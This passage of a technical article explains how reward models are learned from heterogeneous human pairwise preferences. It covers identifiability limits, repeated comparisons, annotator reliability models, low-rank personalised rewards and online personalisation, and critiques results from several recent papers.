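$$\sigma(u)=\frac12+\frac u4-\frac{u^3}{48}+\cdots,\qquad \frac{e^u}{e^u+2}=\frac13+\frac{2u}{9}+\frac{u^2}{27}+\cdots .$$

Averaging over people replaces each power of $u$ with its population average. The first series has no even powers beyond the constant, so an analyst cannot use pairs of answers to learn the average of $u^2$, which measures how much people differ. The second series has every power, so by varying $v$ an analyst can recover all the moments of the distribution of $w$ (the averages of products of the entries of $w$).

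The conditions of the theorem, which Chidambaram and colleagues take from 2012 work by Jeremy Fox and others in econometrics, correspond to the steps of this argument:

- Each person chooses from at least three answers.
- The answer features vary in every direction around zero.
- The moments of $w$ are finite and do not grow too fast, so that they determine the distribution.
- People's weights are independent of the answers they see.

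The last condition is doubtful on a site like Arena, where visitors write their own prompts, and a finite dataset can only approximate the second condition. Even when the theorem applies, it doesn't explain why some people have large weights. They could have strong preferences or answer carefully.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) considers two equally common types of user and constructs a family of different rewards for them that all produce the same pairwise choices. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) adds that some annotators may have no preference and pick an answer only because the form requires one. No estimator can distinguish these forced choices from lasting disagreement using anonymous binary answers alone.

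Chidambaram and colleagues tested the theory on simulated users, each with one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each user chose once from two or three phrases. An expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm then alternated between estimating each user's probable type and training a separate language model for each type. The table gives the accuracy of the best model for each personality.

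| Training | Personality 1 | Personality 2, its opposite | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Types inferred from pairs | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Types inferred from triples | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| True types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Triples helped the two opposed groups, but most of the gap to the results with known types remained. Part of the gain may come from having more data, since a first choice from three contains two comparisons instead of one. The algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best fit, and Chidambaram and colleagues note that it is sensitive to its starting point and may stop at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the fit could still improve.

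### Several answers from the same person

The non-identification proof covers only the case where each person gives one binary answer. Two answers per person are enough to detect disagreement. If half the population has a gap of 2 and half has a gap of −2, a person asked the same question twice gives the same answer 79% of the time, compared with 50% if everyone is indifferent.

But two answers are not enough to determine the average gap. The first row below is the opening example.

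| Population | A chosen twice | One of each | B chosen twice | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% choose A with probability 0.900, 40% with 0.020 | 48.6% | 12.4% | 39.0% | −0.24 |
| 55% choose A with probability 0.938, 45% with 0.071 | 48.6% | 12.4% | 39.0% | +0.34 |

Two answers per person are not enough to distinguish these populations, no matter how many people answer, even though B leads in one and A leads in the other. A third answer per person makes them distinguishable in principle, but a reliable test would need thousands of people because the share who choose A all three times is 43.7% in the first population and 45.4% in the second.

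*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) extends this idea to any number of answers. If a person chooses A with probability $p$, the probability of any sequence of $d$ answers from that person is a polynomial in $p$ of degree $d$. The data therefore determine only the first $d$ moments of $p$ across the population. The score gap $\log(p/(1-p))$ is not a polynomial, so its average can differ between populations that share those moments.

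Ranking options by average utility provably requires a number of repeated comparisons proportional to $\log(1/\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in average utility between two options. This result assumes that utilities are bounded and that the relation between utility and log-odds is known and the same for everyone. Average utility is taken as the target, with no claim that it is the right one.

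The obvious method is to estimate each person's gap by maximum likelihood within the allowed range and average the results. It can need about $1/\Delta^2$ repetitions, because cutting off estimates at the ends of the range creates a bias that more people do not remove. A better method replaces $\log(W/(d-W))$, for $W$ wins in $d$ comparisons, with $H_W-H_{d-W}$, where $H_k=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1k$. This is always finite, and its expected value is

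$$\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k},$$

the first $d$ terms of a series for the true gap. In the opening example, it averages +0.12 with 10 answers per person, which still puts the wrong answer first, and −0.15 with 50.

Another version stops after a random number of answers and gives the later ones extra weight to compensate. In one synthetic test it used only 1 to 2.24 comparisons per context on average, although some contexts needed more. Even this may be hard to arrange, since Aiyer and Shao note that 90,000 users cast the 240,000 votes in Arena's January 2024 data, fewer than three each on average. The theory also assumes that repeated answers are independent, but someone asked the same question twice may remember their first answer.

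### One reward, different reliability

A much stronger assumption makes the problem easier. Suppose everyone has the same reward function, and people differ only in how reliably they follow it. If annotator $s$ has reliability $\beta_s$, then

$$P(i\text{ beats }j\mid s)=\sigma\big(\beta_s(r_i-r_j)\big).$$

The matrix of scaled scores $\beta_sr_i$ therefore has rank 1. The next table shows the effect of reliability for two answers whose rewards differ by 2. Information is the curvature that one comparison adds to the negative log-likelihood of the reward gap when the annotator's reliability is known.

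| Reliability | Chance of choosing the better answer | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.049 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.12 | 0.105 |

An annotator who always tries to mislead is as informative as an honest one if the analyst knows this. If these four types are equally common, a pooled fit estimates the gap as 0.23 instead of 2.

The data determine only the products $\beta_sr_i$ of reliability and reward. Doubling all the rewards and halving all the reliabilities leaves the likelihood unchanged, and so does reversing the sign of both. The analyst therefore has to assume either that most annotators are honest or that most are adversarial, because the likelihood is the same in both cases.

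### Reliability that depends on the annotator's background

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, predict reliability from what is known about the annotator. If $v$ is the difference between the features of two answers, the probability of choosing the first is

$$\sigma\big(s(h)\,\eta\cdot v\big),\qquad s(h)=h_0+a\cdot h .$$

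Here $h_0$ and $h$ describe the annotator, $\eta$ contains the reward weights, and $a$ contains the reliability weights. Fixing the coefficient of $h_0$ at 1 determines the scale and the sign.

The negative log-likelihood is convex in $\eta$ for fixed $a$ and in $a$ for fixed $\eta$, but not in both together. The algorithm alternates between a gradient step on $\eta$ and one on $a$. If it starts close enough to the true values, uses small enough steps and has enough data, then after $T$ rounds with $n$ comparisons,

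$$\lVert\eta_T-\eta^*\rVert^2+\lVert a_T-a^*\rVert^2\ \le\ \rho^Tb^2+\frac{C\log(1/\delta)}{(1-\rho)n},\qquad \rho<1,$$

with probability at least $1-\delta-1/n$. The first term is the remaining effect of the starting error, which is at most $b$, and the second is statistical noise. The theorem also requires sufficiently varied annotators and answers, and only a weak interaction between errors in $\eta$ and errors in $a$. It doesn't provide a way to find a good starting point or rule out bad stopping points elsewhere.

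If the number of rounds grows fast enough with $n$, the final estimate has the same limiting normal distribution as the maximum-likelihood estimate. Its variance comes from the curvature of the likelihood,

$$\tilde I=I_{\eta\eta}-I_{\eta a}I_{aa}^{-1}I_{a\eta},$$

where the subtracted term is the information lost by having to estimate reliability as well. In simulations with three reward weights, nominal 95% intervals for the parameters covered the truth 95% to 96% of the time. Intervals for individual rewards covered it 92% to 95% of the time.

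Liu and colleagues then fitted the model to PRISM, whose 1,500 participants come from 75 countries. They turned ratings of answers into 42,306 comparisons and used 2,048 features from a small language model. The reliability coefficient was 0.283 (interval 0.277 to 0.289) for people aged 55 to 64, 0.009 (interval 0.004 to 0.014) for fluent English speakers, and −0.079 for people unsure whether they had used a language model directly.

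These numbers measure reliability only if everyone shares the same reward. If a group has different tastes, its answers fit the common reward less well, and the group gets a lower reliability estimate. Older participants may simply have preferences closer to the fitted average.

The intervals also look too narrow. Each comparison adds at most a quarter of the squared reward gap to the information about a coefficient. An interval as narrow as the one for fluent speakers would require typical gaps of about 4 or more, but the four example rewards in the paper lie between −0.1 and 1.4.

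### Confidence intervals for choosing an answer

Reward intervals are useful when a developer generates $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest estimated reward (best-of-$N$). The highest estimate tends to be too high, so Liu and colleagues subtract a margin for uncertainty from each estimate, as Zhu and colleagues had proposed. They then choose the answer with the highest lower confidence limit and prove that the expected loss relative to the best available answer shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

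To test this, they generated 128 answers to each of 805 prompts and had a separate reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, score the selected answers.

| Answers to choose from | Highest estimate | Highest lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

The cautious rule improved the score by 0.7% to 2.2%. It did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, counting three variants that also penalise unusual or short answers. The published scores have no standard errors, and no people judged the results. With either rule, choosing from 128 answers gave a lower score than choosing from 20, so the intervals did not solve the problem of selecting overestimates.

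The same paper uses intervals to decide whether one answer is better than another, though its calculation is questionable. It adds the variances of the two rewards on the grounds that the answers come from different language models. But the same estimated weights score both answers, so the errors in the two rewards are correlated. If the answers have features (10, 1) and (10, 0), an error in the first weight shifts both rewards equally and cancels from the difference, yet adding the variances counts it twice. The correct variance uses only the feature difference $v$, and for similar answers it can be much smaller than the sum.

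This may help explain why a comparison of two language models, Zephyr and Dolly, was inconclusive. Zephyr's win rate over 805 prompts was 50.4%, counting ties as half, so it had only six more wins than losses.

### Estimating each worker's reliability separately

When workers answer many questions, an analyst can estimate a separate reliability for each one. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, do this with another EM algorithm. Each round replaces the logistic log-likelihood with a quadratic lower bound, much as Zermelo's iteration uses tangent lines. For a comparison with scaled gap $g$ between winner and loser, the quadratic is

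$$\frac g2-\frac{\kappa g^2}{2}+\text{constant},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\tanh(g_0/2)}{2g_0},$$

where $g_0$ is the current value of $g$, and $\kappa=1/4$ when $g_0=0$. With the rewards fixed, each worker's best reliability is

$$\beta_s=\frac{\sum d_i}{2\sum\kappa_id_i^2},$$

where $d_i$ is the winner's reward minus the loser's in comparison $i$. With the reliabilities fixed, the best rewards solve a system of linear equations. The algorithm alternates between the two and then updates the quadratic.

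Suppose a worker compares answers whose rewards differ by 1 and picks the better one in two cases out of three. Starting from $\beta_s=0$, the formula gives $\beta_s=1/(2\times\frac34)=0.667$. Updating $\kappa$ twice gives 0.691 and then 0.693, which is the maximum-likelihood value, log 2.

The algorithm raises the likelihood in each round and converges to a stationary point, which may not be the best fit. Within a round, maximising the quadratic is a least-squares problem for a rank-one matrix. Shejole and colleagues prove that all local minima of this problem are close to the global minimum if the best-fitting matrix without the rank limit is close to rank one.

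This theorem covers a narrow range of cases. It assumes rewards between −0.1 and 0.1, so the best answer beats the worst at most 55% of the time. It also needs a number of comparisons at least proportional to the number of workers times the number of items. Low rank reduces the number of unknowns to roughly the number of workers plus the number of items, but an analyst with that much data gains little from this reduction. The paper's main real dataset has 4,091 workers and 9,150 face photographs, or about 37 million combinations, but only 250,249 comparisons.

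Annotators in that dataset picked the older of two faces, so the true order is known. The second dataset has 11,763 comparisons of how difficult passages are to read.

| Method | Faces ordered correctly | Time | Passages ordered correctly | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, all workers equal | 79.01% | 0.9 s | 68.04% | 1.4 s |
| Alternating gradient descent, same reliability model | 79.20% | 83.1 s | 69.53% | 77.7 s |
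| EM | 79.21% | 6.6 s | 69.59% | 8.3 s |
| CrowdBT, an earlier reliability model | 79.17% | 138.2 s | 70.02% | 84.3 s |

Modelling workers' reliability hardly helped on the face data, probably because the data collectors had already removed workers who failed easy test questions. When Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers, who made up as many as 44% of all workers, the methods that ignored reliability got much worse, while the EM and gradient methods held up best. EM was also about 13 times as fast as gradient descent on the face data.

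### Letting the preferences themselves differ

A reliability model allows one group's choices to be noisier than another's, but it requires both groups to value the same qualities in the same proportions. If experts want correct, detailed answers and beginners want correct, brief ones, their weights on correctness and brevity might be (1, −1) and (1, 1). Neither weight vector is a multiple of the other, so no rank-one model fits both groups.

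The natural extension replaces the rank-one matrix in the model of Liu and colleagues with one of higher rank:

$$P(\text{first answer preferred})=\sigma\big(h^\top\Theta v\big),$$

where $h$ now lists all the annotator's features and $\Theta$ has a row for each of them and a column for each answer feature. LoCo-RLHF is a method of this form that assumes $\Theta$ has low rank. With 38 annotator features and 2,048 answer features, as in PRISM, an unrestricted $\Theta$ has 77,824 entries. At rank 3 it has 6,249 free numbers, and at rank 1 it has 2,085.

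The model can serve a new user immediately, because it needs only the user's characteristics. But it assigns the same rewards to any two people with the same recorded characteristics. If the 60% and 40% groups in the opening example have the same age, education and country, the fit pools them again and puts A ahead by 0.19.

A shared-basis model avoids this by giving each user separate weights. It learns $r$ reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_r$ from everyone's answers, and user $u$'s reward is

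$$w_{u1}R_1(x,y)+\dots+w_{ur}R_r(x,y).$$

LoRe, a 2025 method by Bose and colleagues, builds rewards from a low-rank basis in this way. Its table of rewards, with one row per user and one column per answer, has rank at most $r$, as in the models of film preferences.

As in those models, fitting a new user's weights is a small logistic regression once the basis is known. Suppose the user makes 24 comparisons in which each basis reward differs by about 1, independently of the others. The curvature for each weight is at most 24/4 = 6, so its standard error is at least 0.41. With five basis rewards, these errors combine to about 0.91 in the predicted reward difference for a typical new comparison. That prediction is rough, but 24 answers would be far too few to fit 2,048 separate weights.

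Learning the basis rewards is harder. If they are linear in fixed features, learning them is the factored problem again, and the most closely related guarantees require starting near the true parameters. With 1,500 users and 2,048 features, the full matrix has only about 3 million entries, so the analyst can solve the convex problem instead.

If gradient descent on the factors stops at a point with zero gradient, that point gives the convex optimum, as in matrix completion, provided the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix has no singular value above the penalty strength $\lambda$. This test is not available if the basis rewards are neural networks trained along with the user weights.

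### Personalisation from 24 choices

All these methods fit an existing dataset. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) studies a service that starts with no data. Users arrive one after another, and each asks a tutoring chatbot 24 questions before leaving. For every question, the system picks two of six teaching styles, such as a rigorous proof or a worked example, and the user chooses between the two answers.

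Each user has a weight for each of the six styles, plus one for a rating of how well the style suits the question. Adding a constant to all six style weights doesn't affect comparisons between styles, so each user has six free parameters to estimate from 24 choices. Even if only the styles mattered and every pair appeared equally often, the estimated difference between two styles' weights would have a standard error of about 0.9 by the end of the session. The proposed method, CODuel, therefore learns a distribution of preferences from earlier users, uses it as the starting point for each new user, and updates it after every choice.

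Regret measures performance by adding up how far each of the two displayed answers falls short of the user's best one. If the best answer has utility 1 and the system shows answers with utilities 0.8 and 0.5, the regret is 0.7. Some regret is unavoidable because the system must show two different answers. If the second-best answer has utility 0.8, the minimum regret is 0.2, so the excess is 0.5.

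On three groups of students and topics not used to design the method, CODuel removed 48%, 44% and 46% of the excess regret of showing random pairs. These figures include the early questions, when the system knows little about the user. Puech and colleagues also computed the best result possible with one fixed set of weights per user, chosen with hindsight, and CODuel achieved 54% to 57% of it.

A language model simulated each student from a written profile and judged the answers. Two authors also judged 204 comparisons by guessing what the described student would prefer. The model agreed with one author 74% of the time and with the other 73%, while the two authors agreed with each other 69.6% of the time. This suggests that the model follows the profiles about as well as a person does, but it isn't evidence that real students choose this way.

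The profiles may also make it easier to learn from earlier users, since real users may have less in common. One group reuses eight hand-written student profiles under new names, and the other two combine the same seven traits, such as tone and answer length. Puech and colleagues include a control in which users share no preference structure, and one of the trait-based groups adds personal quirks, such as a dislike of numbered lists. CODuel still removed nearly half of the excess regret in both trait-based groups.
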